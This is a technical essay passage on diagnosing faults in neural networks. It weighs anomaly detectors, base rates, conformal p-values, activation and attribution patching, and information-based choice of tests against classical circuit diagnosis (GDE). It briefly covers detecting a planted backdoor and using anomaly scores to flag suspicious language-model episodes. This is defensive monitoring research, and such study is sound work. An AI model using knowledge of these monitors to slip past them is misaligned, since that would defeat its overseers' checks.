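GDE has no description of faults either, so it treats all m values of a quantity as equally likely. This assumption causes little error in the circuit, because the reading F = 10 leaves only candidates that include a fault, and any factor they share cancels. An unusual activation never rules out normal operation, which doesn't share that factor, so the factor doesn't cancel. If the uniform distribution in the table ran from −500 to 500, the probability of a fault would fall to 0.023%, below the base rate.

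### Why most alarms can be false

An investigator can avoid modeling the activations by measuring how often a detector raises an alarm on known normal and known anomalous inputs. The base rate still matters. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies while raising false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are anomalous, and the detector flags 90 of them
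- 99,900 are normal, and the detector flags 4,995 of them

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. An alarm still makes an anomaly 18 times as probable as before. If checking an alarm costs $1, checking them all is worthwhile if catching an anomaly saves more than about $57.

The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of inputs that are anomalous | Share of alarms that are correct |
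|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% |

AUROC is the same in every row, because it compares one random anomalous input with one random normal input, however rare the anomalies are.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose one detector scores 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input. A second detector scores every anomaly above exactly 90% of the normal inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. The first can catch 90% of anomalies with no false alarms. The second can't catch any without flagging a tenth of the normal inputs, so with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, at most 1% of its alarms are correct.

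### Findings that do not fit together

Older diagnostic programs also needed a warning that something was odd. Many of them use a Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. If the model doesn't include a patient's condition, or someone has typed in a wrong number, the program still produces probabilities for the diseases it does include.

In 1990 Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a warning based on how well the findings fit together:

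conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y)]

Findings with a common cause should occur together more often than by chance, which makes the conflict measure negative. A positive value suggests a problem. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) points out that "conflict" means something different here than in GDE.

In one example, a burglar or an earthquake can set off a house alarm, and either should also move a seismometer in the house. The alarm sounds, but the seismometer shows no vibration. The conflict is 4.5, so this combination is about 23 (2^4.5) times less probable than it would be if the two findings were unrelated.

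The measure is therefore a likelihood ratio between the program's model and an alternative in which the findings are independent. *On the Detection of Conflicts* calls this alternative a "straw model", which takes less effort to build than a better model. The probability it gives the findings replaces the missing P(a | fault), but the base rate is still missing. If 1 case in 1,000 lay outside the program's model, and the findings in those cases were independent, a conflict of 4.5 would raise the probability that a case lay outside the model to only 2.2%.

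Jensen and colleagues tested the measure on part of MUNIN, a program for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. They entered findings that were supposed to describe a healthy muscle and got a conflict of 23.3, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10 million. The total splits into contributions from different parts of the network, so they could trace it to a small group of findings. The model's builder then realized he had given them 200 microvolts instead of 540 for one finding. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

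MUNIN's builders had earlier tried adding an "other" state to represent unlisted causes. They couldn't work out its probabilities without knowing what "other" was, so they fed the program conflicting data and adjusted those probabilities until the "other" state responded.

A rare but genuine case can also produce a high conflict. Suppose a flood, with a prior probability of 0.001, can set off the alarm without moving the seismometer. Adding floods to the model leaves the conflict at 4.5. Jensen and colleagues show that a hypothesis H explains a conflict away if log₂ [P(H | findings)/P(H)] is greater than the conflict. For the flood, this value is 5.6, so a flood would explain the findings, although its probability is still only about 5%. If the homeowner then sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 84%. The test can link an odd set of findings to a specific cause only if the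 model includes that cause.

### Using the conflict measure to rank diagnoses

In 2007 Flesch, Lucas and van der Weide, in *Conflict-based Diagnosis*, applied the measure to candidates. For each candidate C, they calculate how well the observed inputs and outputs of the device fit together if C is correct:

conf(C) = log [P(inputs | C) × P(outputs | C) / P(inputs, outputs | C)]

A lower value means a better fit. Flesch and Lucas compare this ranking with GDE's in *Comparing GDE and Conflict-based Diagnosis*, using a full adder, a five-gate circuit that adds three binary digits. The inputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1, but the circuit outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0. Each gate has a prior failure probability of 0.001, and a faulty gate outputs 1 with probability 0.001.

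| Candidate | Conflict measure | GDE's posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| [X1] | −0.43 | 0.994 |
| [X1, A2] | −0.43 | 0.001 |
| [X1, A1] | −0.30 | 0.001 |
| [X2, A2] | −0.12 | 0.001 |

If X1 is the only faulty gate, the observed outputs have probability 0.999 given the actual inputs and 0.375 averaged over all eight possible inputs. The base-10 logarithm of 0.375/0.999 is −0.43.

Flesch and Lucas argue that their ranking can be more informative because it separates pairs of faults that GDE ranks equally. But it ranks [X1] and [X1, A2] equally, although the single fault is 999 times as probable. The measure doesn't use the components' failure probabilities. Flesch and colleagues intend this, because they treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis to check against the observations. They therefore calculate the probability of the observations given the diagnosis, not the reverse, so the result,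 like an anomaly score, is not a posterior probability.

Bueno, Hommersom and Lucas (2018), in *An improved diagnostic method for probabilistic consistency-based diagnosis*, consider it an advantage that the measure doesn't need failure probabilities, which are often unknown for human-made systems. However, they show that the measure can mislead when some inputs are unobserved. Suppose an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, has one input at 0 and an output of 1. The other input is unobserved and is 1 with probability 0.9. A working gate would very probably output 1, yet the measure slightly favors a faulty gate, with a score of 0 against 0.04 for a working one.

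Their alternative is to consider how probable the output is under each candidate and how it compares with other outputs that could have occurred. This favors the working gate, because the output has a probability of 0.9 if the gate works and 0.5 if it is faulty. The 0.5 is again an assumption about how faulty parts behave.

### Fitting probabilities to the scores

Statisticians have tried to estimate the missing numbers from the anomaly scores themselves. In 2006 Gao and Tan, in *Converting Output Scores from Outlier Detection Algorithms into Probability Estimates*, assumed that the scores of normal inputs follow an exponential distribution, with many low scores and few high ones, and that the scores of anomalous inputs follow a bell curve. Their method needs no labeled examples:

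1. Guess the shape of each distribution and the share of inputs that are anomalous.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each input is anomalous.
3. Re-estimate the distributions and the share, weighting each input by its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The probability that an input is anomalous depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are anomalous. Suppose normal scores average 1, and anomalous scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. An input that scores 6 has an 89% chance of being anomalous if the base rate is 5%, but only 14% if it is 0.1%. In Gao and Tan's six data sets, between 3% and 9% of the examples were outliers. A batch of 1,000 inputs with a single anomaly would give the method very little to learn from.

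The assumed shapes can also give high scores an absurdly low probability of being anomalous. The bell curve for anomalous scores falls off faster than the exponential distribution for normal ones, so in this example an input that scores 12 has less than a 0.01% chance of being anomalous, even with the 5% base rate. Gao and Tan's simpler method fits an S-shaped curve that always rises with the score, but it assumes that normal and anomalous scores have similarly shaped distributions.

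Hinkamp and colleagues use the word "probability" more loosely. They say their count of out-of-range neurons captures the probability of an anomaly, but a fault isn't 10% likely just because 10% of the neurons are out of range. Their default threshold depends on the expected number of anomalies in the test set, which the user has to supply.

### Guarantees on false alarms

If nobody can describe the anomalies, it is safer to make claims only about normal inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any anomaly score. The investigator sets aside n normal inputs that played no part in building the detector, and scores them. A new input then receives a p-value:

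p = (1 + number of the n inputs that score at least as high)/(n + 1)

If 4 of 999 inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000 = 0.005. A normal input has at most a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value this low, however crude the score is. This does not mean the new input has a 0.5% chance of being normal, because that probability also depends on the base rate and on how anomalies score.

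The guarantee makes no assumption about anomalies, but it requires a clean reference set and new normal inputs from the same distribution as that set. The tests in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* break the last condition by design, with easy questions in the trusted set and hard ones in the test set. A p-value calculated from the easy questions could be too low for a hard question that is normal.

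The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, so an investigator with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms every time they use it. Bates and colleagues give a stricter version that holds for at least a chosen fraction of reference sets, such as 90%, though it can catch fewer anomalies.

Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. In the earlier example this share was 98%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with the highest acceptable false discovery rate, q, and sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values depend on each other because they all come from one reference set.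 Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the average share of false alarms below q.

This comes close to what a posterior probability would provide, and the user doesn't have to know the base rate, but it requires a large reference set. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies and q is 10%. With 999 reference inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 inputs reach that value. About 100 normal inputs will reach it by chance, along with at most 100 anomalies, so even an excellent detector would raise no alarms. The detector would need roughly 10,000 reference inputs to flag any anomalies.

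### Whether unusual activations are the right target

A well-calibrated score may still measure the wrong thing. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine detectors meant to recognize inputs from a different distribution than the training data. They argue that the detectors instead measure either how far the network's internal features are from those it produced in training or how uncertain its choice of label is.

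In one experiment, an image network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats very similar features, because its training hadn't required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. In larger networks, even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't fully separate the two groups, so a better distance formula wouldn't solve the problem.

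This criticism applies only partly to mechanistic anomaly detection. If a network processes a dog exactly as it processes a cat, its mistake comes from a normal mechanism, so a detector of unusual mechanisms should not flag it.

The researchers also found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others. An investigator who doesn't know what a fault looks like therefore can't tell which directions to keep.

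### Failure rates for parts that nobody designed

Even with a perfect detector, ranking causes within a network would require something like GDE's prior failure probabilities. Multipliers of one type can share a failure rate because they have the same design and do the same job, but training produces all the parts of a network together, and the tenth layer of one network may not do the same job as the tenth layer of another. There is also no reason to expect the parts to fail independently.

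Audits can estimate the fault rate of the network as a whole. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This result covers only faults they can recognize, on inputs like the ones they checked, and it doesn't identify which part of the network is faulty. Developers could also train many networks by the same method and count how many learn a particular unwanted behavior. Those counts would resemble a fleet's service records, but collecting them would be expensive, and developers would have to know which behavior to look for.

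Giving every part the same failure rate requires an agreed list of parts. This works well for circuits, where the designer has already made a sensible choice of parts. But suppose an investigator suspects two layers of a network and lists one as a single part and the other as 32 smaller ones. If every part has the same low failure rate, the second layer becomes about 32 times as suspect as the first, only because it was divided more finely. De Kleer and Williams note that the choice of possible differences between model and device determines the "grain size" of a diagnosis. The conflict measure avoids failure rates, but it still requires knowing how each part behaves when it works.

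### Faults that nobody foresaw

The best argument for anomaly scores is that they don't need a list of faults. A method that needs both a failure rate and a description of the resulting activations for each fault will miss one that nobody has imagined, because nobody can supply them. GDE needs no description of faults, but it can still miss a fault outside its list of components. In MUNIN, the conflict measure revealed a data-entry error, which was not among the diseases the program could diagnose.

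False alarms also matter less if little is lost by acting on them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* suggests using scores to filter out suspicious episodes or to trigger a closer look. A developer who discards flagged training examples may barely be affected by losing the 5% of normal examples flagged by mistake.

If people have to investigate each alarm, investigating only the inputs that two detectors both flag can reduce their work. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is anomalous and two independent detectors each catch 90% of anomalies and falsely flag 5% of normal inputs, an input flagged by both has a 24% chance of being anomalous, compared with 1.8% when one detector is used alone. Requiring both flags reduces the share of anomalies caught from 90% to 81%. The chance that a flagged input is anomalous increases less if both detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same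 inputs.

Some early evidence suggests that scores could also help sort anomalies by cause. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares inputs by whether a network's losses on them rise and fall together when its weights change. In an image network with a planted backdoor, images containing the trigger, images altered to fool the network and images of unfamiliar things formed separate clusters. The researchers already knew what each cluster contained. To diagnose an unforeseen fault, an investigator would have to examine the inputs in a cluster and how the network processed them internally.

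## Choosing which internal quantities of a network to inspect

After a detector flags an input, an investigator still has to find out what the network did with it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* leaves this to interpretability methods, which are methods for trying to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations. The investigator has to choose which internal quantities to inspect, so GDE's minimum-entropy rule might seem to apply here too.

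On a circuit board, every reading takes some of the technician's time, whereas a program can record every activation in a network during a single run, adding almost no time per reading. Interventions take longer, because each one means changing an activation and running the network again. A site is any place where an investigator can intervene, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) or a whole layer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron sites for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Testing them one by one would take a month at a thousand runs a second.

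Interpretation is even harder to speed up because people usually have to work out what a site does. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to search for the parts of a network that produce a behavior, but it does not automate explaining what each part computes.

### Replacing an activation and watching the output

The standard intervention is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs:

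1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one site with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the output shifts toward "Paris", replacing the activation was enough to cause that shift in this context. Researchers often measure the shift in logits, the scores that a network gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. If "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 points before the replacement and by 1 point after it, the site's effect is 3 points.

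*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. In noising, the investigator puts an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run, and a drop in performance shows that the site is necessary. In denoising, the investigator puts a normal activation into an altered run to see whether the behavior returns. The two can give different results when, for example, two sites do the same job and the network needs only one of them. Noising either site alone then has no effect, while denoising either one restores the answer.

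The choice of prompts also affects which sites are selected. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Colosseum is made of" would select sites that handle the question instead of the building. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results also depend on the size of the sites and on how the researcher measures the output.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching avoids billions of separate runs by estimating each effect from a gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes when an activation changes very slightly:

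estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient

For a site with many activations, the estimate is the sum of these products. For each pair of prompts, two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients together, give an estimate for every site. Kramár and colleagues then sort the sites by the size of their estimates and patch the top ones exactly, starting with the largest.

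Exact patching soon reveals when a site's estimate was too high. An estimate that is too low does more harm, because the investigator may never test that site. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of these underestimates.

A gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching can be far too small when the output hardly responds to small changes in an activation but responds strongly to large ones. Suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and patching changes the activation a from 6 to −2. The output falls by 0.88. But the curve is nearly flat at a = 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so multiplying the gradient by the change in a gives an estimated fall of only 0.02.

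The other cause is cancellation. A site may raise the score by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1.

Kramár and colleagues reduce the first problem by recalculating the attention step exactly, since attention often has such flat regions. They address the second by repeating the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation. They can also patch random groups of the remaining sites to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they missed.

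### How well the cheap ranking works

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five sites with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. The table gives the range of this error across models, using the best version of the correction for each model.

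| Task | Models | Error of attribution patching | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two people receives an object | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Comparing numbers | 4 | 7–44% | 1–23% |
| Recalling facts | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The correction therefore helps least on factual recall, where the original estimates are worst. In the example with the S-shaped curve, it would raise the estimated fall from 0.02 to 0.10, still far below 0.88.

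A ranking can be useful even if the numbers behind it are inaccurate. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 attention heads that matter most for choosing the right person. But it ranked the head with the seventh-largest effect 27th, so an investigator who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved that head up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and treating a high ratio as a warning sign. For the S-shaped curve this ratio is about 4. In a test on Pythia-410M, another small language model, flagging every site with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so most of the extra checks would have been unnecessary.

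Another way to judge a ranking is to use it to build a circuit, a small set of sites and connections that reproduces the behavior by itself. In the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) keep the top-ranked connections and replace everything else with activations from a different prompt. They then compare the circuit's preference for the right answer with the full network's and average the gap over circuits of different sizes, where a gap of 0 is perfect. They also trained a network with a known circuit and report how well each method ranks its true connections above the others (AUROC).

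| Ranking method | GPT-2, choosing the person | Qwen 2.5, choosing the person | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averaging gradients along the way to the replacement | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

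Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximation in three of the four columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is so slow. They also note that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, for example when two sites do the same job. This objection also applies to attribution patching.

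*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers a later competition on the same benchmark. It reports gains from combining several rankings and from discarding connections whose effect changes sign between samples. Combining rankings lowered the gap for Qwen on multiple-choice questions from 0.05 to 0.04. Discarding the unstable connections worked well on most tasks, but for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions it left a gap of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

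The faster ranking also fails on some problems. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, tried it first, but the circuits it found didn't reproduce the behavior well enough. The study went back to exact patching and tested only attention heads to limit the computation.

### Spending a fixed number of exact tests

An investigator who can run only a few hundred exact tests usually runs them on the sites with the largest estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, reserve some of the tests for a representative sample of sites. On a single prompt, the errors of most estimates have the same sign, so the median error in the sample can correct the estimates for all the untested sites. If the errors in a sample of five are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the method adds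 0.03 to every untested estimate.

With 256 exact tests per layer on Gemma 2 9B, the correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates. However, both methods found nearly all of the ten most important sites, so the correction made the estimates more accurate but left the list of top sites mostly unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also used earlier prompts to learn which sites tend to have large errors, then tested those sites on later prompts. This resembles measuring the wire whose value is hardest to predict. With 16 tests per prompt on the task of choosing the right person, the method lowered the error by 12% in one Qwen model but raised it by 29% in another. Of the methods described here, it is the closest to GDE's, because past results determine where to measure next. But it is designed to reduce the error in the estimated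 effects, and two explanations of an answer may remain equally plausible even when every effect is known exactly.

### Choosing a layer

Investigators also have to choose a layer when they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations. The usual method is trial and error:

1. Label a set of inputs, for instance by whether the network copied its answer from the prompt.
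2. Record the activations in every layer.
3. Train a separate linear probe on each layer, using some of the inputs.
4. Choose the layer whose linear probe does best on inputs it wasn't trained on.

The main cost is the labels, and as with anomaly detectors, an investigator who has none can't compare the layers.

An accurate linear probe shows that a layer contains the probed information, but the network may not use it to produce its answer. Patching can test whether it does. Mueller and colleagues looked in each layer for activations that behave like a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They scored each layer by how often patching those activations changed the output as predicted. On easy science questions, their best method for locating the position variable averaged 76% across Gemma 2's layers and scored 88% in the best layer.

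Choosing the best layer can't make up for a bad explanation. Mueller and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 has activations that represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. The same method scored 31% in the average layer and only 35% in the best. Either the model adds in some other way, or the method failed to find the right activations.

### Large effects that leave the explanation open

Activation and attribution patching rank sites by their effect on the output, whereas a minimum-entropy rule would rank tests by how well their results distinguish between rival explanations. A site with a large effect can be useless for this purpose if every explanation predicts the same effect.

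Suppose two multiple-choice prompts both label their choices A to D. The fourth choice is right in the original prompt, and the second is right in the other. Patching a site with its activation from the other prompt changes the network's answer to the original prompt from D to B. The site might represent the answer's position or its letter, since both explanations predict B. Relabeling the other prompt's choices Q to T and patching again distinguishes the two explanations. The network should still answer B if the site represents the position, but R if it represents the letter.

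Mueller and colleagues include pairs of prompts like these, so they choose tests that separate explanations. They choose these tests by hand when they design the benchmark, and the choice doesn't depend on how probable each explanation is or on earlier results.

Automatic searches tend to follow a fixed order. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output, finds the important connections leading into it, and then repeats the process for the sites those connections come from. Researchers who search by hand are more flexible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a loop of inspecting activations, forming a hypothesis, intervening and revising the hypothesis. This loop resembles a session with GDE, except that the researchers choose the next test by judgment.

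### Three explanations of one answer

An invented example shows what a calculation could add. A user gives a language model a document and asks a question about it, mentioning the answer they expect. The model gives that answer, which also appears in the document. There are three possible explanations:

- the model recalled the answer from its training (probability 0.6)
- it copied the answer from the document (0.3)
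- it repeated the user's hint (0.1)

The entropy of these probabilities is 1.30 bits. To test for copying, the investigator patches the sites that read the document with activations from a prompt whose document gives a different answer. The test is positive if the model's answer changes. The test for the hint works the same way. The expected information from each test is the mutual information between the explanation and the test's result, as in GDE's formula.

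| Test | Chance of a positive result | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a site just before the output | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Test for copying, without errors | 0.30 | 0.88 bits |
| Test for the hint, without errors | 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| Test for copying, wrong 20% of the time | 0.38 | 0.24 bits |

If sites are ranked by how much changing them affects the output, the site just before the output would be at or near the top, because changing it changes the answer whichever explanation is correct. Testing it therefore gives no evidence about which explanation is correct.

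If neither test makes errors, the investigator should test for copying first. If the copying test is wrong 20% of the time, its result has an entropy of 0.96 bits, but 0.72 bits of that is noise, which leaves 0.24 bits of information. The hint test is then the better choice, even though the hint is the least likely explanation. The two tests are equally informative when the copying test is wrong about 9.5% of the time. An error-free test for recall would provide more information than either, 0.97 bits, but the investigator may not know where the model stores the fact.

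Real tests can be much noisier than this. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cases in which a suggested answer had changed a model's response. Patching three attention heads that read the suggestion restored the original response in 17 of 76 cases, and patching three random heads from the same part of the model restored it in 10. In the example, a hint test that detects 17 out of 76 hints would yield less than 0.08 bits of information, even with no false positives.

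Repeating a noisy test can help if the errors are independent. Three runs of the copying test would yield 0.52 bits, slightly more than one error-free hint test. But patching the same site on the same prompts normally gives the same result, so the investigator would have to reword the prompts. Even then, an error caused by patching the wrong sites would recur with every wording.

The time each measurement takes can reverse the choice again, for instance if the copying test takes a minute and finding the sites that read the hint takes a day.

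### When explanations don't predict exact values

GDE assumes that a candidate either predicts a definite value for a quantity or predicts nothing about it. An explanation such as "the model copied the answer" doesn't fit this assumption, because it predicts only roughly how far the output should shift after a patch and doesn't specify the value of any activation.

Experimental design has a way to handle rough predictions. *ProbeAudit* (2026), which is about how AI systems choose scientific experiments, uses a criterion that Box and Hill published in 1967. It favors experiments for which the more probable explanations make very different predictions. If the predictions all have the same bell-shaped uncertainty, the criterion reduces, up to a constant factor, to:

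score = (variance of the predicted results across explanations)/(variance of the noise)

The variance gives more weight to more probable explanations. Suppose the three explanations predict the following shifts in the output, and the noise has a variance of 1:

| Site to patch | If recalled | If copied | If from the hint | Average shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the output | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
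| Where the model reads the document | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Where the model reads the hint | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.81 |

The site with the largest average shift again has the lowest score. If the noise in the document test has a variance of 4 instead of 1, that test's score drops to 0.21 and the hint test becomes the better choice.

Other assumptions of GDE also fail. GDE assumes that measuring a device doesn't disturb it, but patching works by disturbing the network. This does little harm, because the weights don't change and the investigator can run the original prompt again. A bigger problem is that more than one explanation may be true at once. For example, a model might give an answer moderate probability from recall alone and a higher probability when the document also contains it. Allowing any combination of the three routes gives seven explanations instead of three, and each needs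 its own prior probability and predictions. There are no service records from which to estimate the priors.

### Expected information outside the network

In 2025 and 2026, researchers seem to have published little or no work on choosing sites inside a network by how much they should reveal about rival explanations. Researchers do use the idea to choose other experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses it to choose interventions that reveal how an environment works, because passive observation often can't distinguish the possible mechanisms. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a language model's stated beliefs to calculate which biology experiment should be most informative. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as one chosen by the best language model that picked experiments directly, although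 the leading methods tied in one of the three areas of biology. A language model might also supply rough priors for explanations of another network's behavior, but this result doesn't show that those priors would be accurate.

Interpretability researchers may have had little reason to try this, since running a single patch often takes less time than choosing one carefully. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which studies interventions on causal models, estimating the expected information took four to six minutes per step, long enough for a computer to patch many sites in a small network. With three explanations and a few tests, the calculation is trivial, and the hard part is writing down the explanations and estimating how often each test would be wrong. That effort is most worthwhile when each test takes a person hours or days.

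*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that an outside analyst normally selects and interprets the interventions. It proposes a network that learns to predict the effects of changes to itself. Such a network could help estimate what a test would show, but someone would still have to supply the explanations.

A list of explanations that leaves out the correct one can mislead badly. Suppose error-free tests for copying and for the hint are both negative. Recall is then the only explanation left, so it gets a probability of 1 although nobody has tested it. The rule in *ProbeAudit* has the same weakness, because it works from a fixed list and doesn't propose new explanations or experiments. Sherlock's "unknown" mode suggests a partial remedy. If the investigator had initially reserved a probability of 0.05 for an explanation not on the list, that probability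 would have risen to 0.08 after the two negative results. That may be enough to justify testing recall directly when a wrong explanation would have serious consequences.
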